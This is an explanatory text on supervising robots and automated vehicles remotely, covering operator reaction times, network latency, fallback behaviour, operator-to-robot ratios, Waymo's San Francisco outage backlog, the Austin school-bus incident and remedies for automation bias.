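A robot can give its operator more time by sending a warning before there is anything to decide. Lu had 41 drivers approach zebra crossings in a simulator. In one condition, the car asked them to watch the road when it was 12 seconds from the crossing. It asked them to take over only if pedestrians stepped out, 5 seconds before it would have hit them. Drivers handled the takeover better with the early notice and reported a lower workload. A search robot could similarly alert its operator as it turns into a corridor with closed doors, but some of these alerts would interrupt the operator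 when no decision is needed.

### What a remote operator is missing

A driver in the car can feel it slow down and see movement at the edge of their vision, but a remote operator usually cannot. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that situation awareness differs significantly between remote operation and ordinary driving. Royal Holloway (2021), the college where most of them worked, adds in a summary of their work that remote operators will probably need to look at a scene for longer.

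*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions on real roads in Las Vegas when a safety driver inside the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. Remote drivers had to rely on visual substitutes for much of what they would normally feel through the car, and the study identifies this and latency as problems for perception and control. Better displays might restore part of what is missing. Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), found that people reacted faster and more accurately to 360-degree driving videos in a headset than on a screen.

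The most useful timings for this purpose come from *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), which reports how quickly remote drivers answered requests from a 40-tonne automated truck carrying goods to a Nissan factory in north-east England. The requests were for a go or no-go decision, or for the driver to take over. Drivers who had been watching the truck first responded after 2.9 seconds on average and decided after 6.1. Drivers who had been reading on a tablet first responded after 8.2 seconds and decided after 10.3.

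Reading delayed the decision by more than 4 seconds, although drivers needed some of that time to put the tablet down. Few trained remote drivers were available for the trial, so other groups may well differ by a second or two. Still, the operator in our van was busy with other work when the tone sounded, and so resembles the reading drivers more than the watching ones. If the human part of the decision took 10.3 seconds instead of the assumed 8, the patrol robot would have to request a decision nearly 22 metres before its braking point.

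*Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop* (Reisinger, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2026) describes the question of how much notice remote drivers need as largely unexplored. The simulator study put 47 people into urban scenes with varying lead times. In a master's thesis on the same study, Reisinger (2025) found that extra lead time helped most when the scene was complex. Adding sensor data to the video also improved results. Allowing the same amount of time for every request is therefore likely to give operators more than they need in simple scenes and too little in complex ones.

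The evidence is thinner for ground robots. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), people searched a mock disaster site with a wheeled robot while comparing pairs of three-dimensional shapes. In one of two trials, the display included scores for signs of human activity, radiation and interference with the robot's laser scanner. Participants switched control modes sooner with the scores and reported a lower workload. Only 14 people remained in the analysis, which tested twelve outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, so the faster switching (p = 0.04) could be due to chance. A rising score also set off a warning sound, which may explain much of the effect.

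### Network delay in driving and in giving advice

Latency takes up only half a second of the 8.5 seconds in the worked case. It matters much more when the operator is driving remotely, because the operator steers continuously and bases every correction on an old picture. A driver who sees the car drift left will steer right, see no change at first, steer further right and then have to steer back.

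In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. *Improved Perceptual Quality of Traffic Signs and Lights*, a paper on video compression, repeats a stricter limit of 170 milliseconds for the whole loop, including the driver's response. Probably no one could meet that limit, since people commonly need about 200 milliseconds just to react to a light they are expecting.

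The average delay can also be misleading, because remote drivers tolerate small, steady delays better than highly variable ones, according to earlier work summarised in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). A driver can learn to compensate for a constant delay by steering slightly early, but not for one that keeps changing. The delay also continues after the command reaches the vehicle. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the network and the steering mechanism together delayed the car's response by up to 750 milliseconds, and the researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 4 metres during the longest delay.

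For remote assistance, Markey's office found no research or federal standard that establishes a dangerous level of latency. It asked seven American companies for their figures:

| Company | Average one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
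| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | gave no figure | gave no figure |

The office treats the range, from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. That criticism of regulation is fair, but the average delays look less alarming when compared with how long people take to respond. If the delay is the same in both directions, a request to one of Waymo's overseas operators and the reply spend a total of half a second in transit. The truck drivers spent eight times as long reading. For remote assistance, regulators would learn more from the total time between a request and its answer, including the slowest cases, than from the network delay alone.

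Tesla differs because its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The research on remote driving applies directly to them, but Tesla gave no latency figure.

The scene may also have changed by the time a late answer arrives. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous or outdated advice, but a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after relying on a remote assistant's incorrect information. An answer given after 8.5 seconds can be out of date even over a perfect connection, so before acting, the robot should check that the scene still matches the picture the operator saw.

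### Choosing a safe fallback

If the operator cannot answer in the time available, the robot carries out its fallback. Several robotaxi companies design their cars to reach what they call a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, when the connection fails or becomes too slow. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can get to the roadside without help. The same objection applies to any fallback, because the robot has to carry it out alone, often with the same sensors and software that led it to ask for help.

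Stopping is usually the best choice for a patrol robot in an office building because it removes most of the time pressure and lets the operator take a minute to look around. The English truck also stopped when its automation reached its limits, and only then prompted the remote driver to take over. But an adversary who learns that the robot stops whenever it is unsure can delay it by throwing a sheet over a chair.

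On a railway crossing, stopping may be the worst choice. The robot should settle whether to cross before it reaches the tracks, and enter only if there is room for it to clear them on the far side. The time budget ends when the robot reaches the last point where it can still stop before the crossing. If it becomes unsure while on the tracks, it should normally keep moving until it is clear.

An aircraft can wait for an answer only as long as its energy allows. A small helicopter-like drone can hover and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but both use energy. Suppose a drone has ten minutes of battery left, needs six to fly home and keeps one in reserve. It can wait three minutes before it has to turn back. If it can't get home, it needs a landing site that its operators chose before take-off, because a robot that is already uncertain can't be relied on to choose a safe one while flying over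 a crowd.

A robot that stands still under fire is an easy target. Backing along the route it just travelled, which it has already mapped, is often better, but a soldier may now be sheltering behind the robot. Movement and weapons need separate fallbacks because the robot may have to retreat unaided without firing its weapon. Approving a strike needs its own time budget because the operator has to establish who the target is and who else is nearby.

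In some places, the operator cannot answer in time and no fallback is safe. For example, a robot at a rail crossing might be unable to see far enough along the track to know whether a train is coming. The operator can still decide, but only before the robot sets off, by choosing a route that avoids the crossing.

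## Setting how many robots one operator handles

The patrol robot that needed an answer within 8.5 seconds had its own operator. If an operator is helping another robot when a request arrives, the robot must also wait for the operator to become free, and that wait alone can easily exceed 8.5 seconds. Its length depends largely on how many robots share the operator.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can handle at once. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates it from two measurements on a single robot. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore performance.

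Suppose a search robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help (assumed figures). While it works alone, the operator can help six other robots for 20 seconds each, and gets back to the first just as it needs attention. Six others plus the first make seven:

N = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7

The result depends on what level of robot performance counts as acceptable. If the team wants each robot to work closer to its best, the operator has to return to it sooner, and a neglect time of 60 seconds would reduce the fan-out to four. Clutter and branching routes also shorten the neglect time, so a fan-out measured in an empty office will be too high for a crowded one.

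For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose three robots need 20 seconds of help each, and a fourth can be left alone for only 30 seconds. Helping the first three takes 60 seconds, so the team of four is too large, however long those three can work alone.

With seven robots, the operator in the example is always helping one of them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five robots would keep this operator busy for 100 of every 140 seconds, or 71 percent of the time, so under a 70 percent limit the operator should handle four.

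### Time spent waiting

The simple formula also assumes that the operator starts helping the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a robot spends waiting (WT), either because the operator is busy with another robot or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 10 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from seven to 120 / 30 + 1 = 5.

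Cummings and Mitchell studied the effect of waiting time in a simulation where each participant supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. Participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, armed and fired the weapons. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67 percent, and most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness. The number still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated version, where the software carried on unless the operator objected. Such automation should reduce the time drones spend queuing for attention, but a participant can still overlook a drone in trouble.

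Every participant had four drones, so these percentages are the model's predictions, not measurements of how many drones people managed. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit. Robots that send help requests should avoid some of the waiting the two researchers found, because operators notice a tone more easily than a drone drifting off course. This benefit depends on the robot detecting its own problem.

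In earlier simulations cited by Cummings and Mitchell, one operator could handle anywhere from 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, under various levels of automation. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional drone pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed the fleet above a miniature model of the site. The pilots kept their situation awareness with 5 to 10 drones, which is within the earlier range for aircraft. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and reacted to problems as they came up. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit. The conditions were also favourable, because the missions were carefully planned and, while a pilot flew one drone by hand, the others avoided collisions and returned home by themselves.

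Task performance is a poor guide to how many robots one operator can handle, because pilots who only react to problems may still finish an inspection. In the studies that Bray-Miners and colleagues reviewed, adding vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but had inconsistent effects on performance. A police team might search a building just as quickly with eight robots as with four, and discover only on reaching a closed door that the operator no longer knows which rooms are clear.

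### Directing a swarm

An operator can direct many more robots by commanding them as a group. In field exercises for OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, one supervisor directed a large swarm of small aircraft and ground robots around a mock town. The supervisor chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and software chose which robots to send and planned their routes. The supervisor still needed other people to launch the robots, change batteries and watch for accidents.

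For such a swarm, counting the separate decisions that reach the supervisor is more useful than measuring fan-out, because a single command can occupy fifty robots. Fifty robots surrounding a building may need one decision, but if ten of them each find a closed door, the supervisor has ten doors to judge. The display can make this harder, since existing model-table displays for fleet-level planning, according to Xu and colleagues, require the operator to leave the overview to control a single vehicle. Swarming also saves no time on decisions that need individual judgement, above all whether to attack a particular person.

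### Why random requests form a queue

In the fan-out formula the robots take turns. Real requests arrive at irregular times, so an operator may have nothing to do for five minutes and then get three requests in ten seconds. Suppose that each answer takes 30 seconds on average, that requests arrive at random, and that most answers are short but a few are long. Standard queueing theory then gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

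average wait = b / (1 − b) × average answer time

where b is the share of time the operator is busy.

| Operator busy | Wait if requests are evenly spaced and equally long | Average wait if they are random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 s | 30 s |
| 70% | 0 s | 70 s |
| 80% | 0 s | 120 s |
| 90% | 0 s | 270 s |
| 95% | 0 s | 570 s |

Even when an operator is free half the time, the average robot waits in the queue for as long as an answer takes. For the patrol robot, that would nearly double the 8.5 seconds. When the operator is busy more than 80 percent of the time, the wait grows very quickly, because there is too little free time to clear one cluster of requests before the next arrives. If a manager adds two robots because an operator is idle for a fifth of the shift, the extra requests may use up the free time that kept the queue short.

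### Waymo's staffing

Large fleets have the same problem with more operators. Waymo, for example, has about 70 remote assistants and 3,000 cars. If every car were running and sent one request every 30 minutes, and each answer took 30 seconds, the fleet would send 100 requests a minute and keep 50 assistants busy on average. With 70 on duty, few cars would have to wait.

If requests rise by half, to 150 a minute, the company needs 75 assistants. Seventy can answer only 140 a minute, so the queue grows, at first by ten requests a minute. It eventually levels off because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. About 130 cars would then be waiting at any moment, for a little under a minute each. If requests triple instead, the queue levels off only when some 1,500 cars, half the fleet, are waiting about 11 minutes each.

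The true request rate could be very different. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. Waymo's 3,000 cars also don't all run at once. Waymo reports over four million miles of driving a week, or about 190 miles a day for each car. If the cars average 15 miles per hour, each one drives for nearly 13 hours a day, so perhaps half the fleet is on the road at a typical moment. The 70 assistants also include a team that coordinates with emergency services and deals with the aftermath of collisions, and its members can't answer routine questions while they do that work.

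The ratio of one assistant to 43 cars is therefore a poor measure of safety, because the same 70 people could be idle most of the day or close to their limit. To tell which, a regulator would need the number of requests in the busiest hour, the number of assistants then available, and the longest waits. Missy Cummings, the drone researcher, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the events of that December showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

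### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

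In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The filing confirms that a queue formed, but the company did not report how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so the figures for the staffing example are still missing.

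The backlog also affected people who had nothing to do with the cars. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted on behalf of the city's emergency services as well, a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. An emergency line needs staff who don't also handle ordinary requests, since people are most likely to call it when the backlog of those requests is longest.

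Early reports suggested another cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the failure also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach their remote staff. Neither of Waymo's accounts mentions lost connections. Both problems may have occurred, but they need different remedies, because extra assistants can't help a car that can't contact them.

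Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports him, since the signals had been out for about five hours when requests surged. But the number of requests also depended on how Waymo had set up its cars. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment, when fewer cars could ask at once, and kept them as the fleet grew. The rule for asking treats the burden of each request as fixed, but it rises with every car already in the queue.

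Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. One decision about a region can replace hundreds about single junctions. The cars then cross more dark junctions without a human check, which is safe only if the software judges those junctions well.

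Answering requests in the order they arrive may also be the wrong approach. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant helps the car at the back first, that car still can't move until someone moves the one in front. The commentary argues that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

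Fan-out also assumes that robots need help independently of one another, and this assumption can fail just as easily with military and police robots. Smoke spreading through a building may confuse every search robot inside within a minute. An enemy who learns what makes the robots request help can deliberately cause a surge of requests, perhaps by putting the same strange object in twenty doorways, and then attack while the operators are working through the queue.

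### Too little to do

Hiring enough people for such a surge leaves many of them idle on ordinary days. In the Waymo example, 150 assistants could handle three times the usual requests, but two thirds of them would normally have nothing to do.

Psychologists have studied sustained attention since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals on their screens. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the rare double steps. They missed more of these as the session went on, with much of the decline in the first half-hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching is based on this decline, known as the vigilance decrement.

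Cummings later ran drone simulations lasting several hours in which the vehicles needed little attention. Many participants spent much of the time on their phones, reading or talking. Some of them still performed well, so distraction does not always do harm, at least in a simulation, where mistakes have no serious consequences. An operator may even stay more alert by doing something else between requests than by watching a quiet screen. But reading added over 4 seconds per decision for the remote truck drivers, which may be too long a delay when a robot needs a quick answer.

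Fan-out can't be used to find a lower limit on workload. If a robot can work alone for two hours and then needs 30 seconds of help, the formula gives a maximum of 241 robots per operator. Five such robots would keep the operator busy about 2 percent of the time. Adding more would relieve the operator's boredom, but would also raise the number that can need help at once when a problem affects them all.

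It is probably better to fill the quiet time with work that the operator can drop instantly without losing anything. Otherwise, the operator will spend the first seconds after a request reaching a stopping point. In the outdoor trial with the four-legged robot, participants checked the labels it gave to objects, which kept them looking at the scene they might have to judge. Reviewing recent answers or studying the plan of the next building could do the same.

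### Pooling operators or assigning robots to each

An organisation with several operators can put all requests into one queue, which any free operator answers, or assign each operator particular robots. A shared queue shortens the wait considerably. If two operators are each busy 70 percent of the time and take an average of 30 seconds to answer a request, the average wait is 70 seconds with separate robots and 29 seconds with a shared queue. The wait is shorter because a robot no longer waits for one operator while the other is free.

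Sharing requests among all the assistants helps more in a big fleet. In the Waymo example, with 50 of 70 assistants busy on average, only about one request in 200 would have to wait. If each assistant looked after 43 particular cars instead, roughly two requests in three would wait, and the average delay would be close to a minute.

Pooling works best when an operator can answer a request without knowing what happened earlier. Whether a car may cross a dark junction depends mostly on what its cameras show at that moment. In a police search, the operator who sent the robot upstairs may remember a voice behind the second door, and a colleague who takes the next request won't know about it. If the colleague needs 20 extra seconds to catch up, pooling two operators in the example gains little, because it saves 41 seconds of waiting but makes answers slower, which lengthens the queue. A colleague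 who doesn't catch up will answer faster but may not find out about the voice.

Small teams can combine the two arrangements. Each operator keeps particular robots, and a colleague takes over a request only if it has waited longer than a set time. The colleague should then receive a short history of what the robot has seen and what the first operator has decided. Someone also has to record who is now in charge of the robot, or each operator may assume that the other is dealing with it.

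Neither arrangement provides more operators when every robot needs an answer at once. To plan for that case, the team can calculate the number of robots from how long each can safely wait. If the limit is 60 seconds and each answer takes 20, two operators can answer six robots in time, compared with the fourteen that the simple fan-out formula would have given them.

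## Putting the question so that the operator really judges it

An operator who has enough time and is handling only one robot can still give the wrong answer. Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the side of a bus, were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

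### What investigators know about Austin

This sequence comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. There was no crash. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the agent answered, and one more followed the Waymo car past the bus.

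The board has not said why the agent erred, what picture was on the agent's screen, or how long the agent looked at it. If the picture was a still image, it may have caught the strobing lights between flashes. The agent may also have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading. Or perhaps most prompts of this kind concern parked buses with their lights off, and answering "No" had become a habit. These are guesses, and each would need a different remedy.

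The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the board's findings, since the NTSB is still working out the probable cause. The operator's answer was plainly wrong, but someone also chose the wording of the question and decided what the car would do after a "No". According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which points to a final report in early 2027.

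The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so the case cannot show whether overseas staff make more mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, since the usual delay to Waymo's American centres is a fraction of a second and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before the January error, but for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, traces those cases to an August 2025 software release. Cars that had stopped for a bus would start moving again because the software determined that they might be in the bus's way. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. The January error came after that correction and involved a person's answer.

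In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The inquiry should separate cases in which the software misjudged the bus from those in which it acted on an operator's wrong answer, because better driving software may not prevent the second kind.

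Some of these questions don't need to reach an agent at all. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's buses were running, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company refused.

### Why the car accepted the answer

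After what happened in Austin, nobody should take at face value the companies' firm assurances to Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks would not accept a recommendation if following it was unsafe. Zoox promised in its letter that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality".

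In its letter, Waymo says the car is designed to reject unsafe *path suggestions*, and this narrower wording may explain the gap. If an agent draws a route through a cyclist, the car can compare the route with what its sensors detect and refuse to move. In Austin, the agent instead gave the car information about the bus, which the car had requested because its software had not settled the question. Checking for obstacles would not catch the error either, since the lane past a stopped school bus is usually empty until a child steps into it.

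The car could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose its software put the chance that the signals were active at 60 percent. Suppose also that agents wrongly answer "No" for 5 percent of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "No" for 95 percent of the others (all assumed figures). After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.41 ≈ 7 percent

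If passing an active bus counts as a loss of 1,000 and waiting as a loss of 20, driving on has an expected loss of 73, so the car should wait. If agents are wrong only 1 percent of the time in either direction, the chance that the bus is active falls to 1.5 percent and the expected loss to 15, so the car may go. A vehicle that treats every answer as certain would act the same way in both cases.

Waiting was also easy, because the car had already stopped and a school bus normally moves off once the children are aboard. Waymo's letter says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. For a question like this one, the car could have kept watching the stop arms.

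### Automation bias

In Austin the car relied too much on a person. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse, automation bias, in which a person relies too much on a machine. People then act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). An operator makes an error of commission if the search robot wrongly labels the room behind a door as empty and the operator sends it in because of that label. Overlooking a strip of light under the door because the software has not marked it is an error of omission.

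The Austin answer does not clearly fit either kind of error. The NTSB mentions no recommendation from the car. If the agent took the stopped car as a hint that the bus's signals were active, "No" went against that hint. The answer would be an error of omission only if the agent's screen normally highlighted active signals and failed to do so this time.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simplified flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some with gauges alone. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although they knew the gauges were always accurate.

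Cummings applied this research to urgent decisions in a review, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). Its examples include the Patriot missile system and a flight-planning tool for airline pilots, who accepted clearly inferior plans when the computer had generated them. Cummings concluded that software should not make the choice where time is short and conditions keep changing, because no decision aid is reliable enough there. She preferred designs in which the operator takes an active part.

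Holbrook and colleagues came closer to the work of a drone operator in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Across two experiments, 558 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or ally. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, said whether it was enemy or ally, and decided whether to fire a missile. After their first answer, a robot or an on-screen AI agreed or disagreed. Its advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second.

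The images were hard to remember, so participants had reason to doubt their memory, and no lives were at stake. Trained operators with a clear picture might stick to their original decisions more often. Still, participants changed their decisions about killing someone based on advice from a machine that had no relevant information.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), studied who defers to AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them revise their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting without improving their judgment. The participants were members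 of the public answering an online survey, so the pattern may differ among soldiers or police.

Professional skill only partly protects people from accepting a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent. Radiologists judge images for a living and these ones could take their time, whereas a robot's operator often has a worse picture and only a few seconds to decide.

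### Remedies and what they cost

Designers have several ways to make an operator look before answering, and each takes time. The times below are assumptions for a trained operator answering a request with a single picture.

| Remedy | Added time |
|---|---|
| Video before any recommendation | 3 s |
| A description instead of yes or no | 2 s with buttons, 6 s in free text |
| "Unsure" as an answer | None for a clear answer, 10 s or more when someone uses it |
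| The software's confidence | 1 s |
| A sound or touch cue | Almost none |
| A second reviewer | 10 s if one follows the other |

Small additions to answer time also affect staffing. In the Waymo example, 30-second answers keep 50 of 70 assistants busy. Three more seconds per answer would keep 55 busy, and a second reviewer for every request would raise the number needed to 100.

In a video-first design, the operator watches the scene and commits to a judgement before the software shows its own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Designs that made people think before accepting the advice reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, although participants liked the most effective designs least. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, which is very different from a police search.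 In the drone experiments, people also answered first, but then deferred to the machine. Judging first probably works better if the operator's answer stands unless they can point to something in the picture that they had missed.

A robot can ask its operator for a description instead of a yes or no. An operator who has barely looked can answer "Is the room empty?" but not "What can you see beside the desk?" Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with a statement whatever it says, so a prompt such as "Confirm that the room is empty" invites a yes. Direct evidence from robot operators is scarce. The best reason to ask for a description is that the robot can check it. If the operator reports an open door and the laser scanner measures a closed one, the robot can hold still and ask again.

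**"Unsure" as an answer.** Operators who are unsure but forced to choose will guess, and the guess looks the same as an informed answer. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have found that people pick out suspects more accurately when they can explicitly answer "don't know". But operators will answer "unsure" only if they aren't penalized for it. According to Waymo's letter, the company measures agents on correctness and handling time and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. If an "unsure" counts as a slow answer or a failure, agents will learn to guess. The robot also needs a safe way to respond to "unsure", and if it can't wait, that answer should trigger the fallback.

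**The software's confidence.** McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors a simulated aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Instructors who could see its confidence change stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they were quicker to try something else when its advice wasn't working. The display is useful only if it is accurate, because an operator who sees high confidence in a wrong answer has even less reason to look at the picture.

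**Sound and touch.** In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone. In each run, up to three other vehicles closed in from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. Participants followed events on screens, through a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or with both. Situation awareness was higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone, and workload did not rise. The drone was harder to monitor than the car, since hazards could also come from above and below.

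Participants rated their own awareness. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which scores on the same questionnaire tracked people's confidence more closely than their knowledge of the scene, and the agent in Austin may have been fully confident. A vest on a real operator would also vibrate only for hazards the robot had detected. It can direct attention to those hazards faster than a screen can, but it may make people less likely to look for others.

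**A second reviewer.** In a later flight-task experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews made as many errors of both types as people working alone, so sharing a screen is apparently not enough. Reviewers who answer separately should reduce the risk more. In the Austin example, a second independent "No" would cut the chance of active signals from 7 percent to 0.4 percent, and the expected loss from driving on to about 4. But if the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, because both see the same blurred picture, the chance is still about 4 percent and the expected loss is 40, double the expected loss from waiting. A second reviewer should have a different camera angle and should not see the first answer.

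No experiment here compares all these remedies on the same task, so any ranking is tentative. Showing the video first has the most direct support. Separate review is probably worth the extra staff time only for answers that allow the robot to do something dangerous, which may be a small share of the total. If one Waymo request in 20 went to a second assistant, the number of assistants busy in the example would rise only from 50 to between 52 and 53.

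### Rewriting the Austin question

The prompt "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see any lights and had no better answer to choose. In each case, the answer allowed the car to go. The prompt, as the NTSB quotes it, also gave no indication that "No" would send the car past the bus.

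The version below is a proposal, and no one has tested it.

| Part of the request | In Austin | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Not described by the NTSB | Three seconds of live video before the answer buttons appear, with a close view of the side of the bus |
| Question | "is this a school bus with active signals?" | "What are the red lights doing?" and "Where is the stop arm?" |
| Answers | The agent replied "No" | Flashing, off or can't tell; out, folded or can't tell |
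| Consequence | Not mentioned in the quoted prompt | "The car will drive past if you choose *off* and *folded*" |
| What the car does | Drove past after the "No" | Drives past only after *off* and *folded*, and only if its own sensors don't contradict them |

The agent no longer has to decide what counts as an active signal. Three seconds of video covers several flashes, so a light that is dark in one frame will be lit in another. If the agent picks "can't tell" for either part, the car stays put and the request goes to a second agent with another camera view. An answer of "flashing" or "out" needs no second opinion because it only keeps the car waiting.

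When an answer takes time, the car has to check the scene again before it moves. Waymo had a related problem with people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

The new prompt takes about five seconds longer, based on the times assumed above. That delay matters little for a car that is already standing still, but the same layout would be useless for a patrol robot with five seconds in total. A robot that must act that quickly needs a single question about the one fact that decides what it does, and a fallback it can start while the operator is still looking.

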